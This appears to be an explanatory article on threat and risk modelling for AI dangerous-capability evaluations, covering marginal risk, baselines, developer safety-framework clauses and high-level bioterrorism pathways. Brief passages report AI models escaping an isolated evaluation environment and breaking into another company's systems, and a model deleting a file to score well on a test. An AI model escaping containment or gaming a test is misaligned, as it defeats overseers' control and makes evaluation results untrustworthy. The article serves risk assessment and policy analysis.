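# Threat modelling for AI evaluations: how the risk that AI adds to harms such as pandemics is identified

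## What threat modelling means and why AI evaluations need it

Threat modelling means setting out who could cause a given harm, by what steps, against which defences, and with what damage. It comes from computer security, where engineers use it to find a product's weak points before attackers do. AI developers, government institutes and outside researchers have applied it to the harder question of whether an AI system makes a catastrophe such as a deliberate pandemic more likely, and by how much.

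AI evaluations need threat modelling because their tests do not settle how much risk an AI system adds. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a system can do, or help someone do, something that could lead to severe harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of how it plans to handle such risks, describes the main kinds: multiple-choice questions, open questions marked by a person, practical tasks that a model attempts by itself with software tools, and trials in which people attempt something difficult with a model's help. All of these are proxies, because nobody can ethically check whether an amateur with a chatbot would succeed in building a biological weapon. Testers instead check something safer and cheaper, such as whether the model can pass a written test on the subject.

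### What a score leaves open

Suppose a model answers questions about virology better than most virologists do. Whether this makes an attack more likely depends on facts the test doesn't measure. It matters whether the people who want to carry out an attack lack this knowledge, or whether they lack laboratory skill, materials, or the patience to continue through two years of failure. It also matters whether they could have found the same answers with a search engine, and whether somebody would have stopped them anyway. A team of trained virologists gains little from answers they already know, while a novice may learn a lot from the model and still fail in the laboratory.

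Carter Musheno compares harmful outcomes to gates of different heights in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Each actor arrives with part of a ladder, made up of money, training, equipment and staff, and AI can add rungs. The same new rung may bring a well-equipped laboratory up to the gate but leave a novice far below it. On this account, a skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. In Musheno's biology example, non-experts with a frontier model did much better at writing a laboratory protocol than people with only the internet. A separate trial of mid-2025 models in a real laboratory found no significant effect on whether people finished the work.

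In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue, in safety engineering terms, that a capability score is an input to a risk model, though people often treat it as the output. They object that most published estimates of AI risk assess only capability and leave out how attackers behave, which targets they choose and exactly how the harm would occur.

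Low scores also need careful interpretation, because a model's result depends on how hard the testers tried to get a good one. Shah and colleagues cite a case in which researchers improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, using techniques that included better prompting and access to tools. A motivated attacker might make the same effort after the model is released. Shah and colleagues concede that how much effort a fair test should include is an open question.

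### From software to AI

Engineers were drawing up structured accounts of possible attacks by the 1990s. Shostack's *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling* points to Edward Amoroso's 1994 textbook and its attack trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal down into the steps that lead to it. In 1999, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote an internal Microsoft document, "The threats to our products", which introduced STRIDE, a checklist of the ways software can be attacked. In *Threat Modeling*, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues describe threat modelling to programmers as considering how an intruder might attack and then building in defences. *Threat modeling* (2020), a paper from KU Leuven in Belgium, repeats four questions of Shostack's that still organise the work: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job.

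The term "threat modelling" has long had more than one meaning. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, noted that "threat" could mean the attacker or what might go wrong, and that an analyst could start from the assets worth protecting, the attacker, or the software. Microsoft's method started from the software. Shostack thought attackers' resources and motives were especially hard to estimate for a widely used product, because its customers don't all face the same attackers. He was also wary of DREAD, a scheme that scored threats without defining the scales and so made a judgement look like a calculation.

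Both warnings also apply to AI, the first more strongly. In ordinary software security the product is the target, but in an evaluation for dangerous capabilities it is a tool that an attacker uses against another target, such as a hospital network, a city or the human population. The engineers who know the model best may know very little about that target or the people who would attack it. Starting from the attacker, which Microsoft could largely avoid, is the natural approach here.

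An AI threat model therefore has four parts. The actor has particular skills, resources and motives, so a lone novice and a state programme need separate treatment. The path is the series of steps from intention to harm. The defences are whatever now stops people along that path, from the difficulty of the work to the police. The damage is the harm that follows if the attempt succeeds. Shah and colleagues similarly call for realistic descriptions of the most plausible pathways to harm, including the actors, their motives and the expected damage. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) divides the subject into what AI models can do, who might misuse them and under what conditions.

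Some developers don't do threat modelling, or don't publish it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews the documents in which companies explain how they will manage severe risks. It gave one company 0% on defining a method of risk modelling. That company's framework named an actor (someone with only introductory biology) and a harm (a biological weapon), but the review found no stated method for working out how the actor could cause the harm.

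### Harms without an attacker

Some authors prefer the term "risk modelling" because some harms involve no enemy whose motives one could study. Shah and colleagues describe two such kinds of harm, mistakes and structural risks, which they separate from misuse. In their example of a mistake, an AI system that runs a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. In structural risks, harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault.

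Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as building scenarios that run step by step from a source of danger to a harm, and estimating how likely and how severe each scenario is. They treat threat modelling as the sub-category in which an adversary intends the harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, argues for the same distinction. Chin also quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which chose "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. The Code makes model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimation separate duties, as three of the five elements of risk analysis (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu).

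Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it, doesn't fit neatly under either term because it may or may not involve an adversary. If the system knowingly works against its developers, it is the adversary, and Shah and colleagues describe it that way. A gradual handover of decisions to machines, with nobody intending harm, has no adversary. The question hardly arises for a biological attack, since someone must carry it out.

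### Risk, and the part of it that AI adds

In safety engineering, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity; Touzet and colleagues take this definition from an international standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51. The simplest way of combining them is to multiply, which gives the expected harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write it for one type of attack as

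expected harm per year = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from a success. Where an attack needs several steps in a row, P is itself a product: the chance of getting through the first step, times the chance of getting through the next one given that, and so on to the end.

The multiplication explains much of why test scores can mislead about risk. In a hypothetical attack with two steps, half of those who try get through one step and one in a hundred get through the other, so 0.5% of attempts succeed. An AI system that raises success on the easy step from 50% to 90% raises overall success to 0.9%. If it instead raises success on the hard step from 1% to 10%, overall success rises to 5%. A test of only the easy step could therefore show a large improvement and still miss most of the risk that AI could add. The number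 of attempts matters just as much, because the same gain in P adds 100 times as much expected harm with ten attempts a year as with one a decade. AI could also increase N, if more people try because the attack looks feasible, or h, if it makes a successful attack worse.

Uplift is how much access to an AI system improves a person's performance at a task. Marginal risk is the expected harm with the AI system available, minus the expected harm in a stated baseline without it. The baseline includes existing tools, knowledge and defences, and a different choice of baseline can greatly change the result. An experiment can measure uplift, but calculating marginal risk also requires every other term in the formula.

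### The order of work

When evaluators choose a test before identifying the threat, they tend to measure what existing tests already cover. For example, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* lists several abilities that might matter to a biological attacker, including autonomous biological research and the use of specialised biological software by language models, but does not evaluate them because no standard benchmark for them exists. Touzet and colleagues see the same tendency across the field.

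*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), a paper by practitioners at the evaluation company Pattern Labs, proposes working in the other direction, starting with the decision that the evaluation will inform. It follows one example from computer security throughout, in which an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system. The decision determines what is relevant. This official cares about the coming year and one country, and will have experts to interpret the results.

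The official then defines the threat model. The worry is that software developers with no security training could attack critical infrastructure, and the official narrows this to insiders, meaning developers who already work at those facilities. If the country has no nuclear plants, the official excludes scenarios about them.

The threat model is used to identify the critical capability, the ability that would make the most difference to this particular actor. Gekker and colleagues look for bottlenecks, the most difficult parts of the work, and anything that would let an attacker operate on a much larger scale. An insider can already program and knows the site, so help with programming or with scouting the target from outside adds little. Help with moving unnoticed from one machine to others on the internal network would add more, so that is the critical capability in their example.

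The next step is to set the capability threshold, a level of capability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or reconsider release. In the example, the threshold is code that spreads through the network and does damage in 10% of attempts. The 10% figure is a working assumption, and a different official might reasonably pick another. Gekker and colleagues insist that the experts agree on the figure before anyone sees a result. Arguing about definitions at the design stage takes some time, but it is much worse to have the same argument after the test, when a launch is waiting.

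Evaluators design the test only at this point. Gekker and colleagues collect cases of tests that did not measure what they were meant to. One widely used set of security challenges included a maze puzzle that had little connection to security. Another evaluation scored a model on reproducing the contents of a file. The model deleted the file, submitted an empty answer and received a nearly perfect score.

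Shah and colleagues describe a similar order at Google DeepMind, in which threat modelling identifies the thresholds and evaluations then check whether a model is getting close. They define a threshold as the level at which access to the model would significantly increase an actor's ability to cause severe harm relative to existing tools. They acknowledge that this is hard to apply, because putting a number on a phrase such as "meaningfully increases" and deciding which weapons count takes "an enormous amount of threat modeling". Companies have already published part of that work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, finds that company frameworks largely agree on what an uplift study must show: that the model gives non-expert users enough help to reliably produce and deploy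 a weapon, and that the effect is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. These criteria briefly specify an actor, a path and a harm.

If a model fails tasks much easier than those needed to cause real harm, that is decent evidence that it cannot give dangerous help, provided the testers tried hard enough. If it passes, the developer can no longer make that argument for safety, but still does not know how large the risk is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. This precaution was sensible given the evidence they had, but it did not measure the added risk.

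### Why biological attack became the leading case

According to Anterola and colleagues, the main AI companies all track three dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research. People who try to estimate marginal risk have focused most on biology, mainly because the worst outcomes are so large. A biological agent that passes from person to person can spread far beyond the place of release, whereas a bomb does its damage where it goes off. COVID-19 reached nearly every country within months. Many biological agents do not spread like this; anthrax, for example, rarely passes between people.

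Rare events can then dominate the expected harm. Imagine a hundred attacks, of which ninety-nine kill ten people each and one starts a pandemic that kills a million. The average is about 10,000 deaths per attack, and the pandemic accounts for 99.9% of them. An AI system that made the small attacks twice as common would barely raise the expected harm, but one that made the pandemic slightly more likely would raise it a lot. Nobody could see that change in the record of past attacks, because the record contains no such pandemic.

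Biology also has the largest gap between a test and the harm. A cyber evaluation can come very close to a real attack. In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Most biology evaluations end in text, and turning that text into an outbreak would take materials, equipment and a great deal of manual work. Anterola and colleagues give illustrative figures for cyberattacks but not for biology, because they judge the evidence there too thin to support a numerical threshold.

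Chin found no credible claims, as of September 2025, that AI models were suggesting new routes to a biological weapon, and so models the danger as AI helping attackers along known routes. This makes the biological case easier to analyse, because an analyst can start from the steps an attacker would have to take anyway and look for those where an AI system would change the chance of success.

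## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

In the terms already used for expected harm (N attempts a year, a chance of success P and a harm h from each success), marginal risk is

marginal risk = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

The subscript 1 marks the world with the AI system and 0 marks the baseline. An AI system can raise these terms or lower them, for instance lowering them by helping defenders catch attackers. If several kinds of attacker matter, an analyst does the subtraction for each kind and adds the results.

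In an invented example, the baseline is that two groups a year attempt an attack, 1% of attempts succeed and each success kills 1,000 people, so the expected harm is 20 deaths a year. With the AI system, three groups a year try and 2% of attempts succeed, which raises the expected harm to 60 deaths. The marginal risk is therefore 40 deaths a year. An estimate based on an experiment that measured only the success rate would be 20 extra deaths a year, half the true figure, because no test of the model would reveal the third group.

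Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with AI and the risk without it. Nobody can observe both, so at least one must be estimated. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with the baseline, estimating every term in its risk model as if language models did not exist. It draws on historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement, and then estimates how language models change each term. This works better for computer crime than for biological attacks, which have been too rare to provide much data. Estimating the risk with AI also requires assumptions, such as how widely attackers use it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares a world in which attackers get no significant benefit from AI with one in which all of them use it fully. Real attackers will adopt AI unevenly, so this comparison probably overstates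 the marginal risk at any given moment.

Loss of control is an exception. An AI system can't escape its developers' control in a world without AI, so the baseline risk is zero and AI adds all of the risk.

### Relative and absolute uplift

Evaluators can report uplift as a ratio or as a difference, and either figure can mislead when it appears alone. Suppose an AI system raises a novice's chance of success from 0.001% to 0.005% and a trained team's chance from 50% to 60%. The novice has the larger relative uplift, at fivefold compared with 1.2-fold, but the team has the larger absolute uplift, at 10 percentage points compared with 0.004. In 100,000 attempts by each group, novices would have four more successes and trained teams 10,000 more.

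*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the added risk in absolute terms, because the same percentage increase can mean very different numbers of deaths. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) applies a similar argument to attackers. State programmes may get less relative uplift than amateurs because they are already skilled, but a modest improvement could matter more when added to specialist staff, private data and automated laboratories. The paper recommends that evaluators report uplift separately for each group of users and warns against comparing figures from written tests directly with figures from laboratory work.

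The ratio is still useful, partly because it is often the only thing an experiment can measure. A trial can show that people with a model succeed twice as often as people without one, even if nobody knows how often real attackers succeed. The ratio also gives earlier warning. Five successive fivefold increases would raise a probability of 0.001% to about 3%, but the first few would add very little to the absolute risk.

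Even the absolute change in probability isn't enough to determine which case is worse, because the formula also contains h. If the novice's attempt would kill ten million people if successful, and the trained team's would kill ten, an extra 0.004 percentage points for the novice adds 400 expected deaths per attempt, while an extra 10 percentage points for the team adds one.

### What the subtraction removes

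A would-be attacker without AI still has libraries, search engines and published research, and may find a skilled helper. Some attempts would succeed with these alone, and counting them against the AI system would overstate the risk it added. Natural epidemics and laboratory accidents would also continue without AI, so the total chance of a pandemic in a world with AI is not all AI risk. The risk from these epidemics and accidents cancels out when an analyst subtracts the risk without AI from the risk with it, unless AI changes how often they happen or how well people respond.

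Leaving out the comparison with a baseline has caused disagreement. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that openly released language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Other researchers replied that the same information was already on the internet. Both claims can be true, because a model can produce accurate information without adding to what people could already find.

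The subtraction can't show that the existing level of risk is acceptable, though its users sometimes forget this. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that an unsolved danger elsewhere doesn't justify accepting a similar one from AI. If screening of dangerous orders is poor today, a model that exploits this weakness may add little to the risk, but the screening still needs to improve.

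### A framework for openly released models

The approach became prominent in AI policy through a debate about open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model on their own machines. The developer can't monitor that use or take the copies back. Critics feared misuse, while supporters thought many of the alleged dangers already existed. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), an early policy brief proposed judging open models by their marginal risk relative to closed models or existing technology. Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a six-step method.

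1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources and in what way.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them, such as email filters and criminal law.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, meaning what open models add after allowing for the existing risk and defences.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the addition, including with new defences that use AI.
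6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. The risk seemed low at the time for finding software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools to do this long before language models, and defenders could use the new tools as well. They found considerable marginal risk, and no easy defence, for sexual images made without the subject's consent. Image editors had existed for decades, but open models let people without skill produce such pictures of specific individuals. Users could easily remove the safeguards, and victims had already suffered harm.

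Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. The study on biological weapons identified the threat but gave no evidence of marginal risk. They note that the studies were not necessarily wrong, but did not show on their own that open models had increased the risk. The finding dates from February 2024 and concerns much weaker models than today's, so it is weak evidence about the present. It also does not settle who has the burden of proof. A regulator who wants proof of safety before release and one who wants proof of danger before a ban could both accept the finding and still disagree about what to do. The framework was not meant to settle release decisions, since it has no way of weighing benefits against risks. It also covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

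A comparison made at a model's release can also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that later users can train an open model further and weaken its protections, and proposes fixed triggers for re-evaluating it. The framework also finds that most evaluations still don't compare open models systematically with existing tools.

### Before AI, or before this model

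Kapoor and colleagues allowed for several baselines, and the choice has become more important as capable models have spread. In a workshop paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) separate two main types. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for instance one with the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the models already available, especially those that add most to the risk. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

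*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists other baselines, including human performance on the same task and the company's own previous model. The choice of baseline can greatly change the estimate of marginal risk. Suppose, for example, that novices with a new model succeed at some harmful task 2.5% of the time.

| Baseline | Success rate in the baseline | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
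|---|---|---|---|
| Technology of 2023 | 1.0% | 1.5 points | 2.5-fold |
| The developer's previous model | 2.0% | 0.5 points | 1.25-fold |
| Best model already public | 2.4% | 0.1 points | 1.04-fold |

All three rows are correct. A company could report the last one and call the uplift negligible, while a critic could use the first and say that the model more than doubles the success rate. A statement about marginal risk is therefore close to meaningless unless it names its baseline.

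A pre-AI baseline shows how far AI as a whole has raised the risk, which a government needs to know when planning its defences. A company deciding whether to release another model needs a post-AI baseline, which shows how much that release would change the risk. Problems arise when someone uses one baseline to answer a question that calls for the other.

### How small increases accumulate

The main objection to post-AI baselines is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases can add up to a large one that does not appear in any single assessment. Suppose ten models are released one after another, and each raises the risk to 10% above its level with the best model already available. After the tenth release, the risk is 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times its original level, so a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe has become about 2.6%.

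A rule against releasing any model that adds more than 20% to the risk would never apply in this series if the developer used a post-AI baseline, because each model would add only 10%. With a baseline fixed before the first release, the second model would break the rule, because risk would then be 21% above the baseline. The absolute additions also grow, from 0.1 percentage points for the first model to about 0.24 for the tenth, although each is a 10% increase in relative terms.

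The 10% is an assumption, and real releases are less regular. Many models add no risk because they are weaker than those already available. But risk can still build up if models occasionally advance and the baseline moves up after each advance. Alaga and Chen warn that every model may look safe when judged by the risk it adds, while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise describes risk rising across the industry without anyone detecting it. Raman and colleagues think that using existing models as the baseline could easily produce exponential growth in risk. They are especially worried about open-weight releases, because a company can't withdraw an open model that turns out to be dangerous, as it could a closed one, so the model stays in the baseline permanently.

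Other industries also compare new risks with existing ones, but they tend to treat the existing risk as an upper limit. Williams and colleagues cite a principle from European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the best existing one. Applied repeatedly, that rule keeps risk constant or reduces it, whereas a rule that permits any small increase tends to raise it.

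### When an equal model is already public

The case for the post-AI baseline is that a developer can influence only its own decision. If an equally capable model with weak safeguards is already public, an attacker refused by the new model can use that one instead. Withholding the new model then deprives legitimate users of its benefits and protects almost nobody. Under a pre-AI baseline, the new model's estimated risk would include danger that its developer can no longer prevent.

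OpenAI used this kind of reasoning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an August 2025 study of its open-weight gpt-oss models. Its researchers assumed that attackers would retrain the released model for harmful work, so they did this themselves first, trying to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" capability level in both fields. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the gpt-oss models.

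Retraining gpt-oss before testing it made the test much stronger than testing the version with its safeguards in place. The comparison with o3 also tied the result to a fixed level of capability, which a purely post-AI assessment would not have done. But slight increases over the best open models can still accumulate, and gpt-oss is now part of the baseline for the next open release.

Williams and colleagues identify three conditions that must hold for another model to add no risk of deliberate misuse when a riskier model is already available. First, attackers must know that the riskier model exists. Second, they must be able to switch to it easily, which may not be the case if they would have to run an open model on their own hardware. Third, the two models must be no more useful together than either is alone. Williams and colleagues think this third condition is unlikely to hold, since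 attackers can combine models with different strengths. A terrorist may well use the most famous chatbot rather than the most dangerous one, in which case weakening the famous chatbot's safeguards increases the risk even though a more dangerous model is available.

Accidents are different. Bad medical advice from a chatbot, for example, does harm roughly in proportion to the number of people who receive it. Loss of control is also different, because if two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the second nearly doubles the total risk. The existence of an equally risky competitor is therefore very little excuse for adding either kind of risk.

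A deeper problem arises when several developers could each cause the harm on their own. Williams and colleagues compare them to five asbestos mines that employ the same worker in turn, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal disease. Each mine can correctly say that the worker would have become ill without it, but together they caused the illness. Some courts would hold all five liable. A reply to the forum post *Marginal risk is BS* illustrates the problem with invented figures for superintelligent AI, in which the probability of catastrophe is 86.4% with two developers and 89.28% with three. Any one of the three can therefore argue that withdrawing would lower the risk by less than three percentage points, although the risk would disappear if all of them withdrew. The post itself gives the example of a careless laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic,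 which would be no smaller if other laboratories were careless too.

### Clauses about competitors

Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025, and at least six of the frameworks referred explicitly or implicitly to marginal risk relative to competitors.

OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its *Preparedness Framework v2*, published in April 2025. The section allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists four conditions for an adjustment. The company must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025)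 reported criticism of the clause soon after the framework was published.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. The company also promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, and that wording is no longer in force. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July 8, has a separate appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity points out that earlier versions had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better to be honest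 about constraints than to retain promises that a company won't follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will treat the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows weaker security for a model whose capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of less protected public models. Meta's February 2025 framework set a stricter test of causation, under which a model reached the critical level only if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, the test has the odd result that if two equally dangerous models are available, neither reaches the critical level, because neither is necessary for the attack. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

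These clauses also require information that companies rarely have. To use one properly, a company must establish what the competitor's model can do, how well that model's safeguards work, and whether relaxing its own safeguards would leave the total risk unchanged. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had passed the threshold for stronger protections. Judging a competitor's model from public documents is harder, and a company saves money if it concludes that the competitor is reckless. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how each company could end up acting recklessly partly because it expects the others to. OpenAI's fourth condition, staying more protective than the competitor, slows the weakening of safeguards but doesn't stop it, because a company's safeguards can stay slightly better than the worst in the industry while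 both get weaker.

### Whether to subtract help to defenders

A model that helps attackers may also help the people trying to stop them. The formula accounts for this, since better detection lowers P and better treatment lowers h. An analyst who counts only the harmful changes calculates something closer to a gross figure than a net one. Kapoor and colleagues included new defences in their framework for this reason, and Musheno, writing for CSIS, recommends that evaluations record whether a capability also strengthens defence.

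AI's benefit to defenders is easy to find in cybersecurity. Musheno reports that AI systems in a competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. Biological defence depends more on physical work. A model may speed up vaccine design, but people still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine. Raman and colleagues expect useful biological defences to take longer to arrive than defences against cyberattack, with misuse possible in the meantime.

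An AI system's net marginal risk can depend on when its benefits arrive. Suppose that an attack has a 1% yearly chance of killing a million people, an expected 10,000 deaths a year. An AI system doubles that chance, which raises expected deaths to 20,000 a year. It also leads to better treatments that cut the death toll by 30%, which lowers expected deaths to 14,000 a year. If the treatments take five years to arrive, the net marginal risk is 10,000 expected deaths a year until then and 4,000 a year afterwards.

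Defensive benefits also need a baseline. If vaccine researchers could use the model through a restricted programme, releasing it to everyone adds little to defence, and the developer shouldn't credit the whole benefit to the public release. Benefits unrelated to the harm, such as help with schoolwork or cancer research, may be good reasons to release a model, but they should not be subtracted from the risk because they do not make a biological attack less likely. Since defensive effects are usually harder to estimate than the help a model gives in a test, evaluators should report the gross risk and the defensive deduction separately, with the date by which each defence should be working.

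## The paths from capability to harm

An analyst estimates marginal risk for one kind of attack at a time, because different attackers use different agents and fail at different points. The analyst first describes a single path from intention to harm and finds the steps where people now fail.

### How an analyst builds a path

Righetti (2025) defines a path by four features in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI. The actor may be anyone from a few people without specialist training to a world-class team with state backing. The agent may be one that can cause an epidemic, a bacterium prepared to cause mass casualties, a less dangerous microbe or toxin, something that destroys crops, or a new kind of organism that could threaten the whole world. The actor may make the agent, obtain it from a supplier, take it from nature or steal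 it. Harm may then come from a deliberate release, an accident, a threat, or some other way of exploiting possession of the agent.

Righetti lists five kinds of actor, five kinds of agent, four means of acquisition and four routes to harm, which makes 400 combinations. Many of these are implausible, such as a lone amateur creating a new form of life, but a phrase like "AI biorisk" still covers many different threats.

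After picking a combination, the analyst lists its steps and asks what stops people at each one today. Several later authors use a list from *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020). *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) summarises it as a chain that begins with a malicious or misguided intention, which leads to an idea for a biological agent. The actor turns the idea into biological data and the data into a live agent, then grows, tests and releases it.

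The answers depend heavily on the four choices. Someone who steals an agent from a laboratory has to get past locks, staff checks and stock records, but may need little scientific skill. For someone who makes the agent, a lack of scientific skill may be the main obstacle. A trial of whether an AI system can teach laboratory work is therefore useful for assessing the risk from someone who makes the agent, but has almost no bearing on theft. Accidents need separate treatment because the people who cause them may not have meant to harm anyone.

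Writing out a path also shows where defences could go. Chin's flowchart of a biological example runs from a design tool, through the release of an agent, to a pandemic. Safeguards near the start limit what the tool can do, and those near the end make an outbreak less likely or less severe.

### Why very small groups and epidemics

Righetti analyses one combination in depth, which he calls "lone wolf epidemic terrorism". A lone wolf is an individual or a group of up to five people who intend harm and don't take direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An epidemic is an outbreak of a transmissible disease that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. In this scenario, the attackers make the pathogen themselves.

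He chose epidemics because of their scale. He cites research estimating that past epidemics killed about 300,000 people on average. At that level, raising the yearly chance of an epidemic by half a percentage point means 1,500 more expected deaths a year. With most other agents, causing even 1,000 deaths a year would take more than ten attacks that each killed over 100 people, and society would presumably react after the first few. He discusses one exception, a non-contagious agent produced and spread on an industrial scale, which could kill as many people as a pandemic, but a lone wolf probably couldn't carry out such an attack.

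Righetti chose very small groups because they fail most often today, so AI has the most room to change the outcome. He cites a 2024 assessment by Rose and colleagues that gave novices a 0–5% chance of success with a pandemic agent and highly skilled individuals a 55–75% chance. A tool can add at most 35 percentage points for someone who would already succeed 65% of the time, but could in principle add 98 for someone who would succeed 2% of the time. There are also far more novices. Righetti counts about 20 million people with a science degree and enough money to try, compared with roughly 150,000 with a doctorate in laboratory biology.

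A novice has room to improve but may still fail, even with excellent advice. Some specialists also think this scenario has come to dominate the field. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, Sandberg's co-author, argue that the focus on a single "lone wolf virus terrorist" leaves states and organised terrorist groups dangerously under-examined (quoted by almauroni in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*).

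Righetti partly concedes this when he describes his scope. He calls for separate analysis of state programmes and well-resourced groups, and suggests treating his estimates as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI. His scenario is a sensible place to look for a large change caused by AI, but it doesn't follow that lone wolves are the largest biological threat, with or without AI.

### Three barriers and the tests for them

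Righetti groups the obstacles on this path into three barriers. For each barrier, he describes an AI capability that would lower it and a test result that would show that AI has this capability.

| Barrier | Why people fail now | AI capability that would lower it | Test result that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a suitable agent | Few agents could cause an epidemic, and specialists disagree about which | Helping to find or design one | Experts using the AI system produce a design that most of an expert panel think likely to cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19 |
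| Laboratory skill | The work needs practice, and written instructions rarely cover everything that goes wrong | Coaching a beginner and helping to solve problems as they arise | In a randomised trial, the share of science graduates who complete a full virology procedure within three months rises by 10 percentage points |
| Planning and avoiding detection | The attacker must obtain materials and work for months without anyone noticing | Helping to draw up a workable plan | In a randomised trial, science graduates with the AI system write plans within two weeks that an expert panel scores at 7 out of 9 on average |

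He rates the first two barriers as hard and planning as medium. The experts he drew on agreed more about planning than about the other barriers, and he calls the evidence on identifying an agent and on laboratory skill limited. The disagreement about laboratory skill is partly over how much of it is tacit knowledge, learned by doing or from a mentor. In his scheme, passing a test lowers a barrier by one grade, from hard to medium or from medium to easy, but no test result removes a barrier.

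The laboratory test most closely resembles a real attempt to cause harm, because people do physical work and a comparison group does the same work without the AI system. But participants get a working laboratory and nobody is trying to catch them, so Righetti separately estimates how many people who could succeed under those conditions would fail outside them.

The planning test measures writing, so a panel can judge whether a plan looks sound but not whether its author could follow it for six months without making a mistake. The test's criterion is also a fixed score, while the laboratory criterion is a difference between groups. If graduates with only the internet scored 6.8 and those with the AI system scored 7, the second group's plans would reach the threshold even though the AI system had contributed very little.

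The test for identifying an agent is the hardest to trust, because no ethical experiment could check whether the judges were right about an outbreak. A successful result would also be dangerous information. Smith, Rose and colleagues warn in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)* that creating a test can spread the knowledge it was meant to guard, because an evaluation may require someone to complete a task that a weapons developer would also have to complete.

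These criteria don't depend on how the AI system achieves its effect. An AI coach, for example, might work through text or live video of the user's hands. Righetti uses one test per barrier to keep the scenarios simple, and says that in practice evaluators could combine several kinds of evidence.

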